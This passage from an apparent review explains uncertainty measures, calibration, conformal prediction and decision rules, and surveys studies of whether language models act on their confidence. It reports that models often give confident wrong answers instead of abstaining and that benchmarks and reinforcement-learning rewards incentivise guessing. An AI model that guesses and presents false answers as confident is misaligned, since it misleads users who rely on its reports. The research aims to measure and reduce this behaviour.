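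Epistemic estimates could be inaccurate even when entanglement was low. Across 17 methods, their rank correlation with the expected loss due to missing knowledge ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. Every method tracked the spread of the ideal posterior better than this loss, which also includes the model's own errors. If a model is too simple for its data, its members can all give the same wrong answer.

Wizgall and colleagues also trained the methods on white wines and used the epistemic estimates to pick out red ones. Most methods did this well, but so did measuring distance from the training data. Among red and white wines at similar distances, the two methods with the best estimates did little better than chance. Success at spotting unfamiliar inputs is therefore a poor test of whether a method measures epistemic uncertainty correctly.

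Estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are still sometimes entangled in applied work. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), the rank correlation between them reached 0.91 for one model. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) attributes the problem to deriving both estimates from the same predictive distribution. Its method instead trains one part of the model to predict reducible error and another to predict lasting ambiguity in the labels. This substantially lowered the correlation on five benchmarks without making the predictions worse.

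### When the agent can ask a question

In a conversation, the meaning of "reducible" depends on whether the chatbot can ask questions, and even perfect estimates would not fix it. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out, without naming a country. No amount of training would let the chatbot determine from those words alone which release date the user wants, so the uncertainty appears to be aleatoric. But the chatbot could ask, which makes the uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic. If it stops asking, the uncertainty becomes aleatoric again, at least until it has another question to ask.

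*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* takes this dependence as the definition. Epistemic uncertainty is whatever the available experiments can reduce, and a clarifying question counts as an experiment. The reducible part is

H(answer | question) − average of H(answer | question, clarification),

where the average covers the clarifications that the user might give. Suppose the user could equally well mean either of two countries, and the chatbot knows that their release dates differ. Its uncertainty is 1 bit, and asking would remove all of it. If the chatbot knows which country the user means but not the date there, asking the user to clarify would remove nothing, although looking up the date would.

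On this view, an agent's epistemic uncertainty can change even if its beliefs don't, for instance when it gains access to a search engine. Kirchhof and colleagues still consider the two terms useful for training models, especially for choosing which data to collect. They ask researchers to state which definition they use and what the estimate is for.

### Uncertainty as expected loss

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes to start from the decision instead. An agent chooses an action a and suffers a loss ℓ(a, z) that depends on an unknown z. Its uncertainty is the loss it expects when it acts as well as its beliefs p allow:

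h(p) = minimum over a of Σ p(z) × ℓ(a, z).

The choice of loss function determines how to measure uncertainty. Suppose the agent must guess a number and loses the square of its error. The expected loss of guessing a is

E[(z − a)²] = Var(z) + (E[z] − a)².

The agent controls only the second term, which it can reduce to zero by guessing the mean. The loss that remains is the variance.

Now suppose the agent must announce a probability distribution q and loses −log₂ q(z) when z turns out to be true. Its expected loss is

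−Σ p(z) × log₂ q(z) = H(p) + Σ p(z) × log₂(p(z)/q(z)).

The last sum is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so the agent should announce its actual beliefs. The loss that remains is the entropy. For example, if heads has a probability of 0.9, the agent's uncertainty is 0.09 under squared loss and 0.469 bits under log loss.

This approach also defines reducible uncertainty as the agent's present uncertainty minus the uncertainty it would have on average after receiving infinite data. The amount depends on the loss function and on how the agent learns and collects data. A particular dataset can increase uncertainty, as when an agent that was 90% sure of heads discovers that the coin is fair.

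The disagreement score, often treated as a measure of how much uncertainty infinite data would remove, can be a poor estimate of that amount because the model has to predict those data from its current beliefs. The untested coin has a score of 0.279 bits. If the coin is fair, endless tossing will still leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the next toss, so the data will remove nothing. If it lands heads 90% of the time, they will remove 0.531 bits, and if it always lands heads, they will remove the whole bit. The score averages these reductions over all the biases the agent considers possible, so it can be far from the reduction for the actual coin.

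The error shrinks as the agent learns, so the score is least reliable early in learning. In some earlier experiments with small datasets, assuming that infinite data would remove all the uncertainty would even have been more accurate than using the score. An agent that uses the score to decide whether to wait for more data could therefore wait too long or not long enough.

The score is still useful for choosing which example to label next, and often does better than total entropy. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* suggests this is because the score tracks how much the next observation will reveal about the parameters more closely than it tracks how much predictive uncertainty will fall in the long run.

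### Checking probabilities against outcomes

All these measures depend on the model's own probabilities, so a model can have low uncertainty and still be wrong. Checking whether those probabilities are trustworthy requires comparing them with actual outcomes. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, when a calibrated model forecasts a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of those days.

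The usual summary is the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability that the model gives its most likely answer, and calculates

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), then makes another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 26 right (65%). Its calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the predictions, which is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. But if the evaluator puts all 100 predictions in one bin, the average confidence is 78%, the accuracy is 74% and the error is only 0.04, because overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel out. Simeone warns that the score depends on such arbitrary choices, and that no choice of bins both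 averages out the noise and shows exactly where a model is miscalibrated.

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its forecasts are not very informative. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who says 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest is also perfectly calibrated if it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. The Brier score distinguishes the two forecasters. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.25 and the second scores 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

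The Brier score comes from squared loss, as variance does. If the true probability of rain is r, the expected score of a forecast p is r(1 − r) + (p − r)². This is lowest when p = r, so a forecaster who knows r gets the best expected score by reporting it.

Engineers can often improve calibration after training by temperature scaling, which uses one number to make all of a model's predictions more or less confident. Heiss and colleagues point out that this cannot help a model that is overconfident about unfamiliar inputs and underconfident about familiar ones. Their method adjusts an ensemble with two numbers, one controlling the members' confidence and the other how much they disagree. In tests on text classification, an ensemble of five networks adjusted in this way could outperform temperature-scaled ensembles of up to 50.

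Calibration matters for decisions because an agent that sees only a calibrated forecast can maximise its expected utility by acting as though the forecast were correct. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) describes this result, which holds only on average over the cases that receive the same forecast. If it rains on half of days, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

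### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed over several decades, replaces the single probability with a set of possible answers. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes it as requiring no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data. The user chooses an acceptable error rate α, and the method produces a set C(x) for each input such that

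P(the true answer is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

To build such sets for an image classifier with α = 0.1, an engineer might take 99 labelled images not used in training. Each image gets a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label, so a high score means a bad prediction. Suppose the 90th lowest score is 0.8. For a new image, the set then includes every label with a score of at most 0.8, which means a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives 0.7 to "cat", 0.25 to "fox" and 0.05 to "dog", the set is cat and fox.

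The new image comes from the same source as the other 99, so its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores and has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model will need larger sets. The guarantee no longer applies if the new images come from a different source.

The 90% is also an average over inputs. If 80% of images are easy and 20% are hard, the sets could include the right label for every easy image but for only half of the hard ones. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without further assumptions about the data.

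A prediction set can be large because the model lacks knowledge or because the outcome is largely a matter of chance, so its size does not measure epistemic uncertainty alone. For example, to cover the next toss 90% of the time, the set must contain both heads and tails for the tested coin and for the untested one.

### Which agents need the full distribution?

In a July 2026 lecture note, Simeone works out which of these descriptions an agent needs in order to act. An agent that maximises expected utility needs the probability of every possible state, given what it has observed. A risk-averse agent needs only a suitable prediction set. By "risk-averse", Simeone means that the agent maximises its value at risk, the highest utility it can guarantee with a probability of at least 1 − α, not that it has a concave utility function. The result assumes that the agent, or whoever builds the set,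 knows how states and observations are distributed.

Suppose a doctor must choose a treatment for a patient who has one of three conditions, and α is 0.1.

| | Condition A | Condition B | Condition C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Utility of the targeted treatment | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Utility of the broad treatment | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The targeted treatment has an expected utility of 7.3, compared with 5.7 for the broad one, so a doctor who maximises expected utility should choose it. But the highest utility the doctor can be at least 90% sure of reaching is 1 with the targeted treatment and 6 with the broad one, which yields 6 with 95% probability. A doctor who maximises value at risk at the 90% level should therefore choose the broad treatment.

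This second doctor could have reached the same decision from the prediction set {A, B}, which contains the true condition with 95% probability. The rule is to find each treatment's worst result within the set and choose the treatment whose worst result is highest. The worst result is 1 for the targeted treatment and 6 for the broad one, so the rule selects the broad treatment.

If the probabilities of A and B change to 0.50 and 0.45, the set can stay the same, in which case the second doctor's choice does too. But the expected utility of the targeted treatment falls to 5.5, so the first doctor should switch to the broad treatment. The first doctor cannot learn this from the set alone.

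The two doctors also need different amounts of evidence for A before choosing the targeted treatment. If the probability of C stays at 5%, the first doctor should prefer that treatment once A is more than about 52% likely. The second should wait until A is 90% likely, when the set can shrink to A alone.

Simeone proves that any set with the required coverage guarantees the agent at least the worst result in it, but that getting the best value at risk requires choosing the set with the agent's utilities in mind. Kiyani and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for sets with average coverage, the kind that conformal prediction provides. They show that applying one cut-off to the model's scores, as in the cat and fox example, does not generally produce the best sets for this purpose.

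Value at risk also ignores how bad the excluded cases are. If the broad treatment gave a patient with condition C a utility of −1,000 instead of 0, its expected utility would be −44.3 and the first doctor would not choose it, but the second doctor still would. Simeone therefore recommends that an agent concerned with safety also consider the average utility in the worst cases. This average equals the lowest expected utility over a particular credal set, so it connects prediction sets with worst-case rules for agents that have no single probability.

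## Do language models know what they do not know, and do they act on it?

A language model's uncertainty about a factual question with one right answer is epistemic, like uncertainty about a digit of pi. It is harder to measure than an image classifier's uncertainty, because the classifier gives a probability to each label on a fixed list. A language model writes free text, and two differently worded answers may mean the same thing. Researchers therefore estimate its confidence in several ways, which often disagree. Even when an estimate is good, the model may not use it to decide whether to answer.

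### Four ways to read a model's confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the token "B" measures the model's confidence in option B relative to the other options, but it is often too extreme. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) corrected the probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o by temperature scaling, which means dividing the raw scores behind the probabilities by a constant. The best fit was a constant of 4.1. If a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each, this correction lowers the 97% to about 50%.

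Token probabilities are harder to use outside multiple-choice tests. In free text, the probability of a single answer is spread over all the ways of wording it. And when a model reasons in writing, the reasoning usually determines the answer before the final line, so the answer's tokens get a high probability even if the reasoning was little more than a guess.

Researchers can also ask the model how confident it is. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its own answer and had it choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Asking works even when a developer keeps the token probabilities private, and the model can take a whole chain of reasoning into account. But a model can learn to produce confident phrases without learning when they are justified. In all four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed, stated confidence was worse than corrected token probabilities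 at telling right answers from wrong ones. The correlation between the two measures was only about 0.3 to 0.4.

A third approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They group the answers that imply each other and calculate the entropy of the groups. Suppose a model gives a scientist's year of birth ten times, in ten different wordings. If all ten mean 1912, the semantic entropy is 0 bits, although the entropy of the wordings is 3.3 bits. If six mean 1912, three mean 1921 and one means 1930, the semantic entropy is about 1.3 bits.

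The method detects made-up answers that change each time the model is asked, but it misses errors that the model repeats. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each from DeepSeek-V3. Asked three times for Kalai's birthday, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3. Both answers are wrong, but because there are only two of them, the semantic entropy is at most 1 bit. Semantic entropy can also be high because a question is ambiguous, even if the model can answer each reading correctly.

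The fourth approach uses the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers fit a simple formula called a probe, often just a weighted sum, to predict something from the activations, such as whether an answer is right. A probe can detect information that doesn't appear in the output, but it requires access to the activations and a set of examples for fitting the probe.

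Kumaran and colleagues fitted probes to the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, from just before it answered. The activations explained 58% of the variation in the model's token-based confidence and 39% of the variation in its stated confidence. They therefore seem to contain a richer signal, which each of these measures captures only in part. But the activations were no better than the token probabilities at predicting whether an answer was right. This is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The activations scored 0.59 and the token probabilities 0.62.

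In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared several of these measures on a single model. They had trained it to answer questions from the HotpotQA dataset, which require combining facts from different paragraphs, and they also tested it on six other sets of questions.

| Measure of confidence | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
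|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Second model trained to judge the answers | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

Token probabilities ranked the answers best but were far too high. The probe was much better calibrated on familiar questions but hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Every measure was worse calibrated on the unfamiliar questions, where a user would most want a warning.

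### When should a model answer?

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points and abstaining earns 0. If the model has confidence c in its best answer, the expected score from answering is

c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−λ) = c(1 + λ) − λ.

This is at least 0, the score for abstaining, when

c ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

With no penalty the threshold is 0, so the model should always guess. The threshold rises to 0.5 when λ is 1, 0.909 when λ is 10 and 0.990 when λ is 100. A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer if λ is 1, for an expected score of 0.6, but abstain if λ is 10, because answering would then have an expected score of −1.2.

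As with a single bet on a coin, it doesn't matter whether the 80% rests on a lot of evidence or very little. Learning more can make the model bolder by raising its confidence above the threshold, or more cautious by lowering its confidence in an answer from 95% to 60%.

Abstaining often has value, for instance because the model can then look up the answer or pass the question to a person. If abstaining earns *a* points, the threshold for answering becomes (λ + *a*)/(1 + λ). With λ = 10 and *a* = 0.5, the model should answer only if it is at least 95.5% sure.

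### Do models respond to penalties?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models follow this rule when the penalty for an error changes. In their test, RiskEval, the prompt gave ten models from 2025 the scoring system, with penalties of up to 100 points. The models could answer or abstain, and had to state their confidence as a number. The prompt did not mention the threshold, so the models had to work it out from the penalty.

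The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many disciplines), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school-level maths). Raising the penalty hardly changed how often the models abstained. Their stated confidence also stayed about the same, as it should, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Adding an instruction to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

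Wang and colleagues then calculated what the models would have scored if a simple program had applied the λ/(1 + λ) rule to their stated confidence. To compare different penalties, they divided each score by 1 + λ. On this scale, a model that always abstains scores 0, and one that answers everything scores its accuracy minus λ/(1 + λ). When λ is 10, a model that answers everything and is right 20% of the time scores −0.709. The table gives results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more.

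| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Score from its own decisions | Score under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.479 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 0.580 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.888 | 0.499 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.847 | 0.726 | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The rule raised all ten models' scores, but every score stayed below 0, which a model would get by never answering. Most of the improvement probably came from abstaining more often, not from picking out the questions the models could answer. GPT-5-nano gained the most because its stated confidence was usually far below the threshold. Gemini-2.5-Flash gained less because it gave many wrong answers with very high confidence.

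The rule was more useful on GPQA Diamond, where the models' stated confidence was more accurate. At high penalties, it raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.181 to 0.007, slightly better than always abstaining. The rule had little room to improve scores on the easy maths problems, and GPT-5-nano did slightly worse with it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have information about their own uncertainty but don't act on it. They acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from whatever internal signal guides its decisions. The choice to answer might fit that signal better than it fits the stated confidence.

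### Do models use confidence to decide whether to abstain?

Kumaran and colleagues looked for such an internal signal and found that it influences abstention. Their experiment, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, used 1,000 factual questions with four options each and had four phases.

In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options, and the researchers recorded the models' confidence. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. In the second phase, the researchers repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. They told the models that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one, and advised them to play it safe. GPT-4o then answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 56.6%.

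The confidence measured in the first phase predicted these abstentions. An increase of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered GPT-4o's probability of abstaining by about 12 points, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia, or any feature of the wording. Stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities.

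GPT-4o was still not very good at choosing which questions to skip. It was right on 69% of the questions it answered, and its first-phase answers to the questions it skipped would have been right about 60% of the time. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses λ points, answering everything would have scored 0.637 − 0.363λ per question, while abstaining as it did scored 0.300 − 0.134λ. The abstentions therefore raised the score only if λ was above about 1.5, and if λ was above about 2.2, the model should have skipped every question.

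The third phase tested whether confidence causes abstention or merely accompanies it. The researchers took Gemma's average activations on 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted its average activations on 25 low-confidence ones, using only questions it had answered correctly. They then added this difference to Gemma's activations, or subtracted it, on 500 other questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised abstention from about 28% to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

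A statistical analysis attributed about two-thirds of the effect to a shift of probability between the abstention option and the real answers, and about a quarter to a change in how often the model abstained at a given level of confidence. This is good evidence that an internal signal controls abstention, but the signal may not represent confidence alone. The researchers had sorted the questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the difference in activations may partly represent a tendency to abstain.

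In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. Higher thresholds led to more abstentions and to somewhat more accurate answers. But GPT-4o did not apply the thresholds exactly. Apart from a small adjustment for difficulty, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

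with both in per cent. If it had followed the instruction perfectly, this point would have come when the threshold equalled its confidence. Instead, at 80% confidence it was already as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only about 46%. The multiplier on confidence also varied between models, from 0.66 for Gemma to 1.80 for GPT-4o.

These results apply to models and prompts that produced enough abstentions to study. Kumaran and colleagues excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of second-phase questions. With the original fourth-phase prompt, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that made Gemma abstain most reliably when the threshold was 100%.

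### Can both results be right?

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model abstains more on questions it is less sure about, while Wang and colleagues tested whether it abstains more when the penalty for errors rises. A model that abstained whenever its confidence was below 50%, regardless of the penalty, would pass the first test perfectly and fail the second.

The models also had an easier task in the fourth phase of Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. The instruction "Answer only if you are more than 90% confident" gives the threshold, while a model told that it loses 9 points for a wrong answer has to derive it. The models may be able to compare their confidence with a threshold, at least roughly, but not convert a penalty into one, which would explain both results.

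However, the experiments differed in other ways that could explain the results:

- Kumaran and colleagues required a single token as the answer and listed abstention among the options, whereas the models in RiskEval answered in their own words.
- The second-phase prompt encouraged caution, and in the fourth phase abstaining meant asking a better-informed model for advice, which may be more attractive than giving up.
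- RiskEval included much harder questions, and the two studies used different models.
- RiskEval's prompt gave the scoring system but did not ask the models to maximise their expected score, an instruction that the prompts in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) include.

To isolate how well a model converts a penalty into a threshold, researchers would need to give it the same questions under two conditions, one stating a penalty of 9 points and the other a threshold of 90%.

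Until then, developers are safest working out the threshold themselves and applying it outside the model. Telling the model that errors are serious may have no effect, and telling it the threshold may make it too cautious, as happened with GPT-4o. An external rule avoids both problems, but its decisions are only as reliable as the confidence estimates it uses, as the results on Humanity's Last Exam show.

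### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing is a predictable result of how developers train and test language models. They prove that pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate the distribution of a large body of text, leads to some false statements even if the text contains none.

The proof turns a text generator into a classifier. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. The classifier accepts a statement if the language model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. If this classifier often makes mistakes, the model must be giving a lot of probability to false statements, and will therefore produce them. Roughly,

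rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of misclassification.

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only if they appear in its training data. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after pretraining should be at least about as high as the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear only once indicates how many others are missing from the data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

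The exact bound subtracts three corrections. With 364 wrong dates for each person and a billion training examples, the first two come to about half a percentage point each, which would lower 20% to about 19%. The third measures a kind of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to make small. A model could avoid every error by always replying "I don't know", but it would then imitate its training text poorly. So the result doesn't mean errors are inevitable in a finished product, which developers can train further or allow to look things up.

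The second half of the argument is that further training has not removed the guessing because most tests reward it. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which makes λ equal to 0. The threshold for answering is then also 0, so a model gets its highest expected score by never abstaining. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and two models can each answer 60 of them correctly without guessing. One abstains on the rest and scores 60. The other guesses on the rest, and its expected score is 70. With a penalty of 1 point for each error, the first would still score 60, but the second's expected score would drop to 40.

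Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine of them gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale on which an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a passable answer containing errors. They argue that a few special tests for false statements won't remove the incentive to guess while the main benchmarks still reward it. Giving models a search engine won't remove it either, because the benchmarks still reward guessing whenever the search fails.

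Their remedy is to write a confidence target t into each question, along with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for errors. This is the λ/(1 + λ) rule in reverse, so a target of 90% goes with a penalty of 9 points. The instruction gives both numbers, so a model doesn't have to derive one from the other, as it had to in RiskEval. Testers could then check whether the model's answers meet each target without asking it to state a probability.

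The argument shows that guessing is the best strategy on these tests, but on its own it doesn't show that the tests cause models to guess. The link is more direct when developers use the same scoring in training. Many models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards outputs that lead to the right answer. Damani and colleagues describe the standard reward as 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, which gives models the same incentive to guess.

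### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues changed this reward so that a model must also state how sure it is. If the model states a confidence q, its reward is

1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

This is the ordinary reward minus the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

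The model does best by stating q = p, which gives it an expected score of p². Because p² rises with p, it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, so the two goals do not conflict.

Some measures of calibration lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty instead of a squared one, an answer with an even chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model would get a higher reward, 0, by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.

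The researchers tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 20,000 questions based on HotpotQA. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The calibration error was 0.03 with the new reward, compared with 0.37 with ordinary reinforcement learning, while accuracy was only slightly lower, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%. In a separate experiment on maths problems, the new reward reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

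The results on the six unfamiliar question sets support the claim that the ordinary reward encourages overconfidence. Ordinary training raised the calibration error there from 0.40 to 0.46, while the new reward lowered it to 0.21. But on HotpotQA itself, ordinary training also reduced the error, from 0.53 to 0.37. This is probably because the model became much more accurate while remaining very confident, since its stated confidence was no guide to which answers were right.

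An error of 0.21 is still large for a model that has to meet a threshold of 0.909. The new reward also doesn't teach a model to abstain, because even an answer with a 10% chance of being right has a positive expected reward of 0.01. It encourages the model to report its confidence accurately, but a user or another program still has to decide when to rely on the answer. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence a model expresses about its reasoning.

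Developers can instead reward abstention directly. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer earns zero, and "I don't know" earns *a* points, a model should answer only when its confidence is at least *a*. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstention substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But this training builds in one threshold, which may be wrong for a user to whom a wrong answer does more or less harm.

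### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025 to counter the incentive to guess. It asks difficult factual questions and scores models by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Abstaining scores zero, so λ is 1 and a model should answer if it is at least 50% sure. At launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

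The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one.

The leading models of autumn 2026 differ widely on this measure. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), Artificial Analysis reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The rate can also vary with effort, meaning how much computation a model spends on reasoning, and Gemini 4 Carbon's was only 4% at medium effort.

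Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, with 79% of its answers correct. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is roughly 57% of the 21% it didn't get right. Although it has the most correct answers, it is far from the best at abstaining when it can't answer correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model, has the third-lowest such rate, 8%.

Some developers have made more progress than others. On an earlier version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*. The rate was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the lowest on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard at that time was 17%. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the figures are not strictly comparable,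 but this is unlikely to explain so large a change in Google's models.

The hallucination rate is an imperfect measure of how often models knowingly guess, because it counts confident errors as hallucinations and lucky guesses as right answers. A model could also get a rate of 0% by never answering.

Which model is better therefore depends on λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly and 12% incorrectly, so it scores 79 − 12λ points per 100 questions. Suppose another model answers only 50% correctly but has a hallucination rate of 4%, so that it answers 2% of questions incorrectly and scores 50 − 2λ. Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 67 to 48 when λ is 1, but the other model leads once λ exceeds 2.9. When λ is 10, the other model scores 30 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores −41, unless the user has a confidence estimate good enough to filter out most of the wrong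 answers.

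## How should an agent choose when it has no single probability?

The rule that a model should answer once its confidence reaches λ/(1 + λ) works only if that confidence is a single number. An agent whose beliefs form a credal set has a range of values instead. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such agents. These rules can lead to different acts even in a very simple choice, and they differ on whether an agent should take more risk once its range narrows.

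### One choice with three options

Suppose an agent assigns event S a probability range of 0.2 to 0.7 and must choose one of three acts. The payoffs are in units of utility, so they already reflect ordinary risk aversion.

| Act | Payoff | Expected utility if S has probability 0.2 | Expected utility if S has probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 if S happens, otherwise 0 | 20 | 70 |
| B | 45 for certain | 45 | 45 |
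| C | 100 if S does not happen, otherwise 0 | 80 | 30 |

A Bayesian would first settle on one probability. With a mean of 0.45, the expected utilities are 45 for A, 45 for B and 55 for C, so the Bayesian chooses C.

The other rules use the whole range. Each act's expected utility changes linearly with the probability of S, so its highest and lowest values are at the two ends of the range.

### Rules that give each act a score

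Maxmin expected utility ranks each act by its lowest expected utility over the credal set P:

V(act) = minimum over p in P of EU_p(act).

The scores are 20 for A, 45 for B and 30 for C, so the agent chooses B, which guarantees 45. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the rule to Abraham Wald, Leonid Hurwicz and I. J. Good in the early 1950s. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out which preferences the rule represents.

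Gilboa and Schmeidler started from the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Suppose an agent prefers one act to another, and a coin toss will decide whether it gets the act it chooses or some third act. The axiom requires the agent to keep its preference whatever the third act is. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act has the same payoff whatever happens, a condition they call certainty-independence. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which an agent that is indifferent between two acts must like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. They prove that these axioms, together with some standard conditions, hold exactly when the agent follows the maxmin rule for some credal set.

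The three acts show why a maxmin agent cannot satisfy the full independence axiom. The agent prefers B to A, but prefers a fair coin flip between A and C to one between B and C. The mixture of A and C pays 100 with probability 1/2 whether or not S happens, so it scores 50. The mixture of B and C scores only 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 30 = 37.5. The preference reverses because C pays exactly when A does not, so it hedges A. Mixing with a sure payoff never causes a reversal, because a sure payoff cannot hedge anything.

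The agent would therefore like to toss a coin between A and C, since the toss scores 50 and B scores 45. But if the coin lands on C, the agent would rather switch to B, because C alone scores 30. It benefits from the toss only if it can commit to following the result.

The usual objection to maxmin is that it is too pessimistic. The agent treats S as unlikely when it evaluates A and as likely when it evaluates C, although both cannot be true. Hurwicz's rule softens this by giving a weight w to the worst case and the rest to the best:

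V(act) = w × lowest EU + (1 − w) × highest EU.

A then scores 70 − 50w and C scores 80 − 50w, so C beats the sure 45 when w is below 0.7. When w is 1, the rule is maxmin.

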